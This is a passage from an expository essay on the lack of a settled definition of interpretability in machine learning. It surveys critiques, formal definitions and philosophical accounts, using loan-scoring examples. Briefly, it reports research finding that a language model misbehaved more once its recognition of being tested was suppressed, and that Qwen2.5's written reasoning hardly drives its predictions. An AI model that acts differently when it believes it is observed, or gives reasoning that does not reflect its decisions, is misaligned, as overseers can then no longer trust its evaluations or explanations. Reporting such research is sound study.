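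### Causes that remain conjecture

In the short symposium essay *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) proposed two further causes. One is that researchers sometimes accept an attractive visualization as the only evidence that a model is interpretable. A third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' sample fit this description, since they offered only convincing examples.

Such pictures can be misleading. Nauta and colleagues cite the finding by Adebayo and colleagues that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using the network. Someone who saw the outline of a dog might conclude that the network had recognized the dog by its shape. But reliance on pictures explains missing tests better than missing definitions, because a researcher could define interpretability exactly and still offer only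 a picture as evidence. Such reliance was also becoming less common by 2020.

Lipton also argued that researchers have little career incentive to state the meaning, because universities and companies judge them on technical work, and machine learning conferences publish algorithms that their inventors call interpretable but seldom publish work on what such claims mean. The finding that 77% of papers mainly propose a method is consistent with this. A comparison with rejected papers would give stronger evidence, since conferences may publish little conceptual work because they receive little, but nobody has made one. The incentives may also have changed since 2017. In 2026 one of the three conferences that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed published their criticism of the field, which proposes no new explanation method. Moshkovitz and colleagues still think reviewers need to give more credit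 for stating a problem well.

The most speculative suggestion is that a vague word attracts money and readers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability, that students are keen to work on it, and that many established language researchers adopted the label to show that they were part of the conversation. This is good evidence that the label is attractive, but not that its vagueness makes it so, since people who worry about dangerous AI might fund the same research under a precise name. The evidence also concerns "mechanistic", and nobody has shown the same for "interpretable".

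### What the missing definitions cost

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) calls interpretability a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together. Researchers who appear to be answering one another may therefore be discussing different things. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a dispute over whether a language model's attention weights explain its output. In 2019, one team published *Attention is not Explanation*, and another replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

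Moshkovitz and colleagues blame such disputes partly on the word "faithful", which researchers test for in ways that measure different things. To test a saliency map, some replace the network's weights with random ones, some alter the picture, and others retrain the network. A method can pass one test and fail another, so two teams may disagree about whether it is faithful without either having made a mistake.

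Claims that use an undefined word are also hard to refute, because the person making them can choose the meaning after hearing an objection. In the short loan score example, LIME gives both inputs a weight of zero for an applicant with ten years in the job and one late payment. Suppose a developer calls this explanation faithful, and a critic objects that the formula subtracts four points for every late payment. The developer replies that he meant faithful only to the lender's decisions on similar applicants, all of whom are approved. If he had said so at the start, the critic could have asked how similar they had to be, and pointed out that with five late payments the score would be 3 and the lender would refuse.

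Researchers may also build methods for needs that nobody has checked. Lipton's title is an imaginary researcher's claim about what doctors will not accept. He argued that few people in machine learning had bothered to ask doctors what they did want, though he gave no figures. Asking is less important when everyone agrees on the task. An engineer can build a program that sorts ripe fruit from unripe, for example, without knowing much about the fruit trade. People do not agree on what they want from interpretability, and some of their demands may be impossible to meet. If people want a lender's software to understand what a loan is, no method of explaining its predictions will satisfy them.

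Zytek and colleagues did check, during a year of work with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model used more than 400 inputs to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. People had chosen the inputs by hand and described them in ordinary language, so the inputs were interpretable by the usual definitions in the literature. The team then showed the social workers how much each input had contributed to a score. The social workers' confusion and distrust came mostly from the inputs, and less from the model or the type of explanation. One input was labeled "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to the social workers unrelated to abuse.

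The same team found different problems in cybersecurity and medicine. Security analysts looking for infected computers preferred the original activity logs to the statistics that the model used, because they needed to see which internet addresses a suspect machine had tried to reach. Doctors who were shown predictions of complications after heart surgery found some summary figures harder to interpret than the measurements behind them. In the child-welfare case, the inputs met the literature's working definition, but nobody had checked that definition with the people who had to make decisions, so asking authors to write one down would not have been enough.

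Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those assumed they were because the explanations matched what they expected. More people had chosen a method because it was easy to use or popular than because it was backed by rigorous research. But 26 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. People who had a good experience may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found that data scientists can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Even so, the answers are some evidence that methods can be useful before anyone has defined what they are supposed to achieve.

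### Whether the definition can wait

Sciences often advance before their central terms are defined. Biologists, for example, have never agreed on a definition of life. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a version of this argument based on deep learning, where engineers found designs that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, such as how many photographs a network labelled correctly, which researchers could use whatever they thought "learning" meant. Research on explanations has no comparable measure, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

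Their reply is convincing for methods whose inventors promise to make a model understandable to doctors or loan applicants. It is less convincing where researchers can measure success without using the word "interpretability". When Lindsey's team suppressed a language model's recognition of tests and the model misbehaved more often, the result did not depend on any definition of the word. Moshkovitz and colleagues largely accept this, since they do not aim their criticism at research on a network's internals meant to advance scientific understanding. The comparison with biology has the same limit. A biologist can measure how fast a cell divides without defining life, but someone who claims to have found life on another planet has to say what would count as life.

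Doshi-Velez and Kim point to privacy and fairness, where researchers turned their aims into formal criteria early on, which helped rigorous work flourish. But the formal criteria did not settle what the ordinary words mean. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* notes that "bias" still mixes legal, philosophical and statistical meanings that people have to separate.

The same paper acknowledges that suitcase words can be useful in everyday speech and as names for an aspiration, perhaps because one broad idea connects their meanings. A workshop on "interpretability" can bring together people who study weights, explanations and users, and some of them will learn from each other. But if a bank reads that a method makes lending models interpretable, it needs to know more, such as whether the method will help the bank's developers or its customers.

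Moshkovitz and colleagues ask authors only to state what a method explains and to whom, precisely enough to test but not necessarily in mathematical terms. They hold up the counterfactual explanation as an example, which identifies the smallest change to an input that would reverse a decision. Anyone who doubts such an explanation can make the change and run the model again.

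## Attempts at one formal definition

A formal definition of interpretability should provide a test that a model passes or fails, with the same result whoever applies it. It should also guide developers who want to build a model that passes. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a definition actionable if it does both, and argue that no existing definition does. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for terms a human can understand, but give no formal way to tell which terms those are. Rudin and colleagues explain how to train a model under a constraint, but leave the choice of constraint to the developers. Barbiero and colleagues propose four mathematical conditions instead. Two earlier groups had tried simpler approaches, one measuring how much a recipient gains from an explanation and the other how hard it is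 for a computer to answer questions about a model.

### What the recipient gains

Tomsett and colleagues knew of no formal, quantifiable definition earlier than the one that Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017) proposed in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*. It applies to procedures that pass on information. The recipient, which they call the target model, may be a person or a simple program such as a linear model. Researchers measure the recipient's errors at some task, let the procedure pass on its information, and measure the errors again. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

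e(M′) ≤ δ × e(M)

where M is the recipient beforehand, M′ is the recipient afterwards, and e is the expected error on the cases that matter. A smaller δ means a more interpretable procedure.

A longer version of the paper, *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), calculates δ for several published experiments. In one, 47 students judged from symptoms whether patients had a disease. Guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. The rate was 3% when students were given one kind of rule (δ = 0.06) and 18% with another kind (δ = 0.36). In a chip factory, an engineer used a short list of rules learned from production data to trace a problem to the gas flows, then fixed it. The share of faulty wafers fell from 20% to 19%, so δ was 0.95.

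Dhurandhar and colleagues require improvement because otherwise any statement could count as an explanation of anything. They compare the test to a parent who judges a teacher by examining the child before and after a lesson. If the child does worse, δ is above 1, and they call the teacher "interpretable but bad". When they used neural networks of different sizes to teach a simple model to read handwritten digits, the most complex network was not necessarily the most helpful.

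The recipient must also remain the same type of model. A linear model can accept new weights but cannot use interactions between inputs. This rule is hard to apply. In one example, a linear model predicted medical costs from 32 broad groups of diagnoses. The procedure added 19 narrower groups, and the model's average error fell from 103.64% of the mean cost to 95.83%, a δ of 0.925. Dhurandhar and colleagues admit that the extra inputs made the model more complex in the standard mathematical sense. They allow the inputs because experts could still understand them, but this relies on the human judgement that the formula was meant to avoid. Applying the rule to people is even harder, since nobody can specify what type of model a loan officer is. If she copies a black box's recommendations, her errors may fall sharply even though she has learned nothing about lending.

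People also don't always want an interpretation in order to reduce measured errors. Correcting the asthma weight in the pneumonia study would make the model fit the hospitals' records slightly worse, so δ would be above 1 on those records, even though the correction might save lives. The definition would give the right result only if researchers measured errors on patients whom hospitals had treated according to the model's advice, and no such patients existed yet.

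### How hard the questions are to answer

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer a question about a single decision, so their definition doesn't refer to people. Model type A is strictly more interpretable than type B with respect to a question Q if answering Q for A belongs to a class of problems K₁, answering Q for B is at least as hard as any problem in a class K₂, and K₂ strictly contains K₁.

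The easiest class here contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. They expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems to be harder still. Barceló and colleagues studied models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, and proved these results (the lending versions of the questions are invented):

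| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few of her answers must an applicant change to reverse the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of her answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If only some answers are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

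Neural networks never do better than linear models or trees, which fits their reputation for being hard to interpret. Linear models are more interpretable than trees on the second question but less interpretable on the third.

For example, suppose a lender gives 5 points for having no late payments, 4 for owning a home, 3 for a steady job and 2 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 8. An applicant has all four. The smallest set of facts that guarantees approval can be found by adding the facts in order of points, largest first, until the total reaches 8. The first two give 9, which is enough whatever the others are, and no single fact would be enough. The same method works for 10,000 inputs. In a decision tree, the answers on the applicant's path always guarantee the decision, but a smaller set of facts may also guarantee it. For instance, a tree might ask about home ownership first,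 then ask about late payments in both branches and decide on that answer alone, so the path contains two facts when one would be enough. To find the smallest set, a computer has to compare branches, and nobody knows a quick way to do that for every tree.

Counting is easier for trees than for linear models. Of the 16 possible applicants in the points example, 7 reach 8 points, as you can check by trying every combination. With 100 inputs there are too many combinations to try, and nobody knows an exact shortcut that works for all weights. In a tree, a leaf three questions deep covers one-eighth of the possible applicants, so a computer only has to add up the shares of the leaves that end in approval. But the difference is smaller than it looks in the table, because Barceló and colleagues also proved that a computer can count quickly for linear models with small whole-number weights, and can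 closely approximate the count for any linear model.

A bank that must give applicants the shortest possible reason for a decision could therefore call linear models more interpretable, while a regulator who wants to know exactly how many kinds of applicant a model approves could say the same of trees. Under this definition, which type is more interpretable depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues accept this and say a more robust definition would have to avoid depending on particular questions. They do not claim theirs is definitive, since most people define interpretability in relation to humans.

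The definition also ranks types of model, not individual models. It can sometimes separate networks by depth. For the first question, a restricted kind of network with 6 layers is more interpretable than one with 36, if an unproved assumption about complexity classes holds. But the short loan score and the huge linear model rank equally because both are linear. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic, and states the underlying idea that a model is interpretable if a computer can work out an explanation efficiently. The huge linear model passes this test for the second question, although the smallest reason for a refusal might list thousands of engineered inputs.

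### Four symmetries

Barbiero and colleagues define a model as interpretable to a particular person if it satisfies four symmetries, where a symmetry is a change that leaves something the same, such as a quarter turn of a square. They intend this definition to cover earlier informal ones, such as Miller's and that of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. The paper states the symmetries for models that output probabilities, but they are easier to follow for a model that gives one definite answer.

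Inference equivariance means that the person can correctly predict the model's output. Let m be the model, h the person's mental model of it, and τ a translation from the model's numbers into the person's terms. Then for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

In other words, running the model and translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and letting the person predict the output. Given the input (4, 1), the short loan score returns 1, which translates as "approve". A loan officer who reads "four years in the job, one late payment" works out a score of 7 and also says "approve". The broker who correctly predicted every refusal at the new factory fails this test because he would be wrong about a worker who had been there for a year.

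Checking every input is usually impossible. An image of 10 × 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Information invariance is meant to make the check manageable. It requires a much smaller summary Z that keeps everything in the input X that matters for the output Y:

X → Z → Y, with I(Y; X | Z) = 0 and H(Z) ≪ H(X)

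Here I(Y; X | Z) is the information that the input still gives about the output once the summary is known, and H measures how much something varies. For example, a program that tells cats from dogs does not need the brightness of each pixel. If four yes-or-no facts about an image contain everything relevant, a person has only 2⁴ = 16 combinations to check. But the condition alone rules out very little. Any black box that always gives the same output for the same input satisfies it, because the output can serve as the summary. So the summary also has to mean something to the person.

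Concept-closure invariance supplies that requirement. It says that the model's variables must have the same meaning as the person's words. Barbiero and colleagues treat a concept as a set of descriptions T paired with a set of objects M:

β(T) = M and γ(M) = T

β finds all the objects that fit every description in T, and γ finds all the descriptions that fit every object in M. A translation is sound if the new description picks out the same objects. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is sound, but translating it as "un" (one) is not. Two people can also use the same word for different things. Suppose the short loan score counts a payment as late after one day, while the loan officer counts it only after 30. For an applicant with two years in the job and one payment that arrived two days late, the model calculates 3 + 4 − 4 = 3 and refuses. The officer calculates 3 + 4 = 7 and expects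 an approval.

Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the person can reason about. If someone can think only in straight-line effects, the model must be linear. Let Im be the collection of models that are interpretable to the person and Hm the collection of their possible mental models. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, to require a map F from Im to Hm such that

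E₂(F(m)) = E₁(m) for every model m in Im

E₁ and E₂ place the two collections inside the larger collection of all probabilistic models. The equation therefore means that every interpretable model is also one of the person's possible mental models, without any change.

These conditions do give developers guidance. The concept bottleneck model follows them by first predicting human-defined concepts and then making its decision from those concepts alone. A bank could train a network to read an applicant's years in the job and number of late payments from a scanned file, then apply the short loan score to those two numbers. If the network misread a payment date, the officer could correct the count and see the new decision. Barbiero and colleagues show that such corrections and "what if" questions are both forms of Bayesian inference, which updates a probability in light of evidence. A single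 algorithm could in principle handle both.

### A model that one person can follow and another cannot

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate structural invariance with XOR, the function that the bank needs to flag joint applications with only one signature. Let x₁ be 1 if the first applicant has signed and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for the second. The model adds up a total and converts it into a probability:

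total = α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The bracket equals 1 if exactly one person has signed and 0 otherwise. The paper does not specify values for α and β. If α is 4 and β is −2, the total is 2 when exactly one person has signed, which gives an 88% probability that the file needs a flag. In all other cases the total is −2, and the probability is 12%.

A student can think only in linear-logistic rules, which use the same conversion but a simpler total:

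w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A researcher can also think in rules with one bend:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + b

The student can match the first three rows of the table below by choosing b = −2, w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 4, but these values also determine the fourth row. The researcher chooses the same three numbers and sets a₃ to −8.

| Who signed | Model's total | Student's total | Researcher's total |
|---|---|---|---|
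| Neither | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| First only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | −2 | 6 | −2 |

When both have signed, the student predicts a 99.8% probability of a flag, while the model gives 12%. No other weights would make the student match the model. In any rule of the student's kind, the totals for "neither" and "both" add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the totals for "first only" and "second only". In the model, the first pair adds up to −4 and the second to 4. The student cannot match even the model's decisions, because the first sum would have to be negative and the second positive.

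The researcher's extra term is zero unless both people have signed, so it can lower the total for that case without changing the others. It is the same nonlinearity as unit s in the signature network described earlier. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

### The person's mental models

This verdict depends on what the student can think. The paper describes the properties of a person's mental models as "assumed to be given" and offers no method for discovering them. A real student might be able to memorize the four rows of the table, or remember that the bank flags files with exactly one signature, but the mathematics doesn't show whether she can.

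Interpretability also depends on the choice of concepts. If "exactly one person has signed" is a concept that the student and the model share, and x₃ is 1 when it is true, her linear rule 4x₃ − 2 always gives the right total. The model is now interpretable to her, although its behaviour has not changed.

It may also be wrong to assign each person one fixed range of mental models. In the experiments by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, whether weights or rules helped people more depended on the data. A developer applying the definition would have to find out, for each task, what the intended users can reason about, probably through the kind of experiments Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend.

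The other cases depend on similar assumptions. The short loan score is interpretable to an officer who can do the sum and who counts late payments the same way the model does. The huge linear model has the right form for someone who thinks in weights, but its engineered inputs do not match anyone's concepts. The deep decision tree uses plain questions, so its interpretability depends on whether the officer's mental models include trees with 20 levels. The large language model is not interpretable to any human reader, unless someone can rewrite it using concepts and rules that a person could use to predict its output.

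### What the definition excludes

Barbiero and colleagues argue that several popular approaches fail their definition. They reject feature attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, because these work with the original inputs and do not guarantee a smaller summary that keeps everything relevant. Decision trees that use raw pixels fail concept closure. Sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance because the network may combine their features in arbitrary ways. Concept-based models that pass their concepts to an ordinary deep network also fail it. An unconstrained network fails in fields that require a particular structure. For example, if doctors expect a risk score never to fall as a symptom gets worse, a network that may break this rule is not interpretable to them, even if it is accurate.

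The case against trees on raw pixels is the most persuasive, because a question like "is pixel 37 brighter than 0.4?" means nothing to most people. Still, a person could work through a tree of five such questions by hand in a minute, so by Lipton's definitions it would be simulatable but not decomposable.

Excluding feature attribution and sparse autoencoders is odder. The definition describes models, but these are methods for studying models. Applying LIME to the short loan score does not make the score harder to understand. A sparse autoencoder may help researchers discover what a network represents, even though it does not make the network simple enough for a person to simulate. The definition therefore covers models that a particular person can follow and leaves out most of what researchers mean by post-hoc and mechanistic interpretability.

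### Replies to objections

Barbiero and colleagues consider three objections, including Kevin Murphy's view that there will never be a universal mathematical definition, partly because interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that three of their four symmetries refer to a person, so the definition can be universal in form even though a model may be interpretable to one person and not to another. They add that without formal principles the field has only produced ever longer lists of desirable properties. They derive many of these properties from the symmetries. Sparsity, for example, is one way to achieve information invariance.

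Another objection is that four symmetries may not be enough. For instance, researchers have not agreed on what "simple" means, and they may discover new properties. Barbiero and colleagues answer that they designed the symmetries to capture properties already in the literature, and that other researchers can add to them or refine them. Allowing such changes makes the framework flexible but weakens the claim that these four suffice. If researchers can add a symmetry for every missing property, no counterexample could count against the general approach.

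The remaining objection is that many interpretability researchers do not know the mathematics. Barbiero and colleagues accept a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but point out that each symmetry has an intuitive version. None of the three replies explains how to discover a person's mental models.

### A changing definition

Researchers have not settled on the number of symmetries. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) had defined interpretability by inference equivariance alone and treated the other requirements as ways to make it checkable. They concluded that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and a suitable person. They also concluded that interpretability comes in degrees, because a person may predict a model's outputs correctly on only some inputs.

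A newer version, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, has three symmetries. The model's concepts must rise and fall with the person's, its output may change only when those concepts change, and it must combine them in a way the person can handle. The paper turns each symmetry into a quantity that is zero when a model complies. For a person who thinks in straight lines, for example, a function f of a concept c must satisfy

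f(c) = ½ × (f(c + d) + f(c − d))

for every distance d. The function f(c) = c passes. For f(c) = c², the right-hand side is c² + d², so it fails by d².

Measurements like this let researchers test models that people cannot follow. When the team asked the language model Qwen2.5 for predictions with written reasoning, the model violated the second symmetry by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The small input changes that affected the prediction were mostly different from those that affected the reasoning. The team concludes that such reasoning is not enough to make a model interpretable, since the prediction hardly depends on it.

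More surprisingly, the new version's comparison of methods also lists linear models and decision trees as failing all three symmetries, along with LIME, SHAP, sparse autoencoders and the account of induction heads. Linear models and trees fail because nothing in their design guarantees that their inputs match human concepts. This matters little for the short loan score, because the bank can check that everyone means the same thing by a late payment. But the definition groups linear models with unexplained neural networks, so it isn't useful to a bank without that extra check.

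The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. To test it, the team trained small language models on simple stories. A model that predicted each word using only 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. Adding a second part that could use other information closed most of the gap. The team trained the two parts so that switching off the second leaves the concept-based part unchanged. But without the second part, the model predicted about as badly as the one that used only concepts. The accurate version uses information outside the concepts, so the experiment does not show that a model can predict well from human concepts alone.

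*The Standard Interpretable Model* treats the problem of mental models more clearly than the paper on four symmetries because it separates the assumptions about a person from what follows from them. It argues that researchers should use studies with people to choose the assumptions, and can then use mathematics or measurement to settle whether a model complies. Different assumptions give different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates give different geometries. In the XOR example, arithmetic proves that no linear-logistic rule matches the model, but only an experiment could show that the student is limited to such rules.

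## Whether a single definition is possible

Every formal definition so far leaves people something to choose, such as a task, a question or the range of a person's mental models. The informal senses leave a choice too, because they give different verdicts on the same five test cases:

| Sense | Short loan score | Huge linear model | Deep decision tree | Large language model | Loan officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
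| Simulatability | Yes | No | One decision yes, whole tree no | No | No |
| Decomposability | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes, if a bank trained it | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Post-hoc explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Reasons based on how the world works | No | No | No | Yes, but they may not explain the output | Yes |

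A bank comparing a huge linear model with a deep decision tree cannot say which is more interpretable until it decides whether it wants a guarantee about training or inputs that people can understand. Training provably finds the best weights for the linear model, but most of the model's inputs mean nothing to a reader. The tree uses questions that a reader can understand, but its training procedure may miss the best tree.

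The last row comes from Lipton, who returned to the subject in his 2017 essay. He asked whether a linear model is interpretable and gave three answers. It is interpretable in the sense that it is simple. A post-hoc method might provide verbal explanations for it. But it certainly provides no explanation of what it depends on in the world. He wrote that the answers are "nearly opposite" for a human decision-maker. A loan officer cannot list the steps in her brain, but she can say that people who miss payments are often short of money and so less likely to repay.

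Some doubt that people can explain their own decisions. Lipton replied that every speaker at his conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they had expected it to lead to a trip to California. He accepted that people lie and leave things out, but pointed out that these sceptics keep asking others for reasons.

In 2017 this was a contrast between machines and people. A language model is now judged nearly the same way as the loan officer, because it can write a paragraph about why missed payments matter, but nobody can work through its calculations. The main difference is that researchers can examine and alter the model's internals.

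### Conflicting uses

The table supports a short argument against any single definition:

1. A definition has to agree with the accepted uses of a word.
2. Some accepted uses of "interpretable" give opposite verdicts on the same case.
3. No consistent definition can give both verdicts.

If all three are true, no definition can agree with every accepted use.

Lipton noted in 2016 that people can explain their decisions although their brains are black boxes, so two popular notions of interpretability give opposite verdicts on whether people are interpretable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* said in 2018 that not much had changed since 1994, when the computer scientist Yves Kodratoff called the concept ill-defined and urged universities and industry to find an objective definition.

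Calling something interpretable if it has at least one of the properties in the table avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't distinguish between the five cases. All of them qualify, because a post-hoc explanation is available for each. Requiring every property excludes all five, even the short loan score.

Räz met the same difficulty with only two kinds of model. Linear models and small decision trees are standard examples of interpretable models, so he looked for a mathematical property they share. But a small tree need not be linear, smooth, continuous or monotonic. The only functions both kinds of model can represent are constants, which return the same output for every input. A lender could easily understand such a model, but it would give every applicant the same score and so couldn't help decide who gets a loan.

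The premise that a definition has to agree with accepted uses is weak, because scientists often revise how a word is used. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish because excluding them allowed better generalizations about anatomy and descent. Researchers could likewise decide that loan officers, and models with only post-hoc explanations, are not interpretable.

There has to be a reason to revise a definition, though, and the new one has to keep most of the clear cases. A definition that excluded the short loan score, for instance, would seem to describe some other property. Biologists roughly agreed on what their classification was for, whereas people want interpretability in order to contest refusals, find faults, check for discrimination and learn about the world. Each of these purposes favours a different revision.

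### Dependence on the person and the purpose

The computer scientist Kevin Murphy concluded in 2023 that there will never be a universal mathematical definition because, as Barbiero and colleagues report, interpretability depends on the user and the task. His argument needs two premises:

1. Whether a model is interpretable depends on who wants to understand it and why.
2. A universal definition has to give each model the same verdict for everyone.

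An invented case supports the first of these. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe a mortgage applicant called Lucie, whose bank refuses her because a neural network gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections. It explains that the developers trained the network on millions of past credit assessments, and it lets her watch her own data, a list of about 100,000 numbers, pass through the layers. An engineer who wanted to copy the network would have learned most of what he needed from this, but Lucie still does not know whether the problem was her income, some late card payments in her early twenties or the people she follows on Twitter.

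What people can learn about a model also depends on what they can do to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look, weigh and feel the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, a bank that rents a language model over the internet can change an application and compare the outputs, but it cannot alter the model's activations, so it will miss any structure that only altering them would reveal. Gambhir and colleagues therefore say that fully understanding a model's structure requires more than analysing its computations. It also depends on whether people can query the model, see its code and parameters, read how its developers trained it, and train it again.

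Whether a model is interpretable depends on the person and the purpose, but a definition can include both as variables. Toxicity similarly depends on the species and the dose. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a child can kill a dog, so toxicologists state the species and the dose.

*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) does something similar by treating the interpreter as a second information-processing system. System B is δ-interpretable by system A for a given input if A can produce a sequence of results, each less than δ away from the matching step in B. For the applicant with four years in the job and one late payment, the short loan score takes two steps, 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 − 4 = 7. A loan officer who thinks a late payment subtracts only three points gets 11 and 8. Her second step is off by 1, so the score is interpretable by her if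 δ is 2 but not if δ is 0.5. The definition is not symmetric, so an officer may be able to follow the score even though the score could never reproduce her reasoning.

Barbiero and colleagues, in their reply to Murphy, also make the person a variable. This answers him if he meant that mathematics cannot represent how interpretability depends on the user. But he may have meant that no formula can determine whether a model is interpretable until someone supplies facts about the user. The reply does not answer that objection, because their own definition needs those facts.

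A definition with variables also has to specify how to compare models across people. Suppose a bank measures how often people correctly predict the decisions of two models. Developers are right 95% of the time about model A and 90% about model B, while applicants are right 60% of the time about A and 80% about B. If both groups count equally, B scores higher, at 85% to A's 77.5%. If the developers' results count nine times as much, A scores higher, at 91.5% to B's 89%. No fact about the models shows which weights are right. Weights are unnecessary when one model is easier for everyone. The short loan score, for example, is probably easier than the huge linear model for developers, staff, applicants and auditors.

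Räz found a similar problem inside a single algorithm. MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) combines features of linear models and trees, and it chooses its final model by weighing accuracy against simplicity. It measures simplicity by adding two penalties, one for using many inputs and one for splitting their ranges in many places. Räz reports that no theory determines how to balance the two. He concludes that such trade-offs make it hard, and perhaps impossible, to give each model a single degree of interpretability. A yes-or-no definition would need both such a degree and a principled cut-off.

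This doesn't make interpretability a matter of taste. Beisbart and Räz argue that people weigh the aspects of interpretability differently, but that whether someone has dealt with a particular aspect is an objective fact. For example, whether Lucie's bank has told her which facts lowered her score doesn't depend on how she feels about the answer.

### Dependence on explanation and understanding

The remaining argument concerns the words in which people define interpretability:

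1. People define interpretability in terms of explanation or understanding.
2. Philosophers disagree about what explanation and understanding are.
3. A term is no clearer than the terms that define it.

On this view, the meaning of "interpretability" will stay unsettled until philosophers agree.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a good explanation. Kim (2021), in *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, lists theories of explanation from the 1940s onwards, whose proponents hoped to find a single theory that was best for every case. Pragmatic theories, which treat context as part of the explanation, followed in 1980. Kim doubts that anyone will find a single best theory that ignores context.

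The dispute over whether understanding has to rest on truths directly affects whether people can be said to understand neural networks. Suppose three short rules reproduce 90% of a network's lending decisions. If understanding can rest on a simplification, a loan officer who uses the rules and knows roughly where they go wrong has some understanding of the network. If it cannot, the rules give her none, and any completely true account may be too complicated for her to follow. Beisbart and Räz suggest that explanations must be true, but that people may gain understanding from idealized models. They acknowledge that this position is controversial, and it fails if understanding something just means knowing an explanation of it.

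The premise about clarity is doubtful, because a useful measure can come before a settled theory. Scientists had good thermometers in the early eighteenth century, more than a hundred years before they agreed on what heat is. The textbook chapter *Interpretability* accepts that a mathematical definition is difficult, but offers a working definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. Researchers can measure this by counting correct predictions, without a theory of understanding.

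However, thermometers filled with different liquids gave similar readings, which suggested that they measured the same thing, whereas measures of interpretability often disagree. In the apartment experiments, for example, measuring how well people predicted a model's output gave a different result from measuring how well they caught its errors. A researcher can measure the first precisely and still learn little about the other things people want from interpretability. There is little evidence yet of a single quantity that a better theory could describe.

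### What kind of concept this leaves

None of these arguments proves that a single definition is impossible. Someone could define interpretability as how well a given person can do a given task using what they can learn about a model. But unlike an ordinary definition, this one leaves the person and the task unspecified, so it would describe one ability for developers who predict outputs and another for applicants who contest refusals.

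Perhaps "interpretable" stands for several concepts, as "light" means both "not heavy" and "not dark". If one person calls a pale, heavy suitcase light and another says it isn't, they need not disagree, because the first may mean its colour and the second its weight. Simulatability and algorithmic transparency fit this pattern, since the huge linear model meets the conditions for algorithmic transparency but not those for simulatability. Unlike the two meanings of "light", though, the senses of "interpretable" are related, because nearly all of them concern what people can learn about a model.

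The senses can also be divided further. Even understanding the function that a trained model computes takes different forms for linear models and trees. Räz denies that this makes the word ill-defined. He points out that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether a given proof works. But the analogy is only partly reassuring, because every proof has to meet the same standard, that its conclusion follows from its premises, and researchers have not agreed on a comparable standard for interpretability.

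Under Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, the senses of a term can be related without sharing a common core. He observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature that makes them all games. Instead, they share overlapping similarities, like the members of a family.

The things called interpretable overlap in different ways. The short loan score shares its form with the huge linear model and its plain inputs with the tree, and an applicant can learn something about a refusal from any of the three, as from the loan officer. But they seem to have no common feature that distinguishes them from other things. The best candidate is that a person can learn something about the model, but this is too broad, because a person also learns something about a model by reading its price. Describing interpretability as a set of overlapping similarities therefore fits,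 but it gives a bank no way to test whether a new model is interpretable, since almost any two things are similar in some way.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed another kind of concept, which he called essentially contested. People argue endlessly about what counts as art or democracy, he thought, and their arguments can be reasonable even though no argument will settle the matter. He gave seven conditions:

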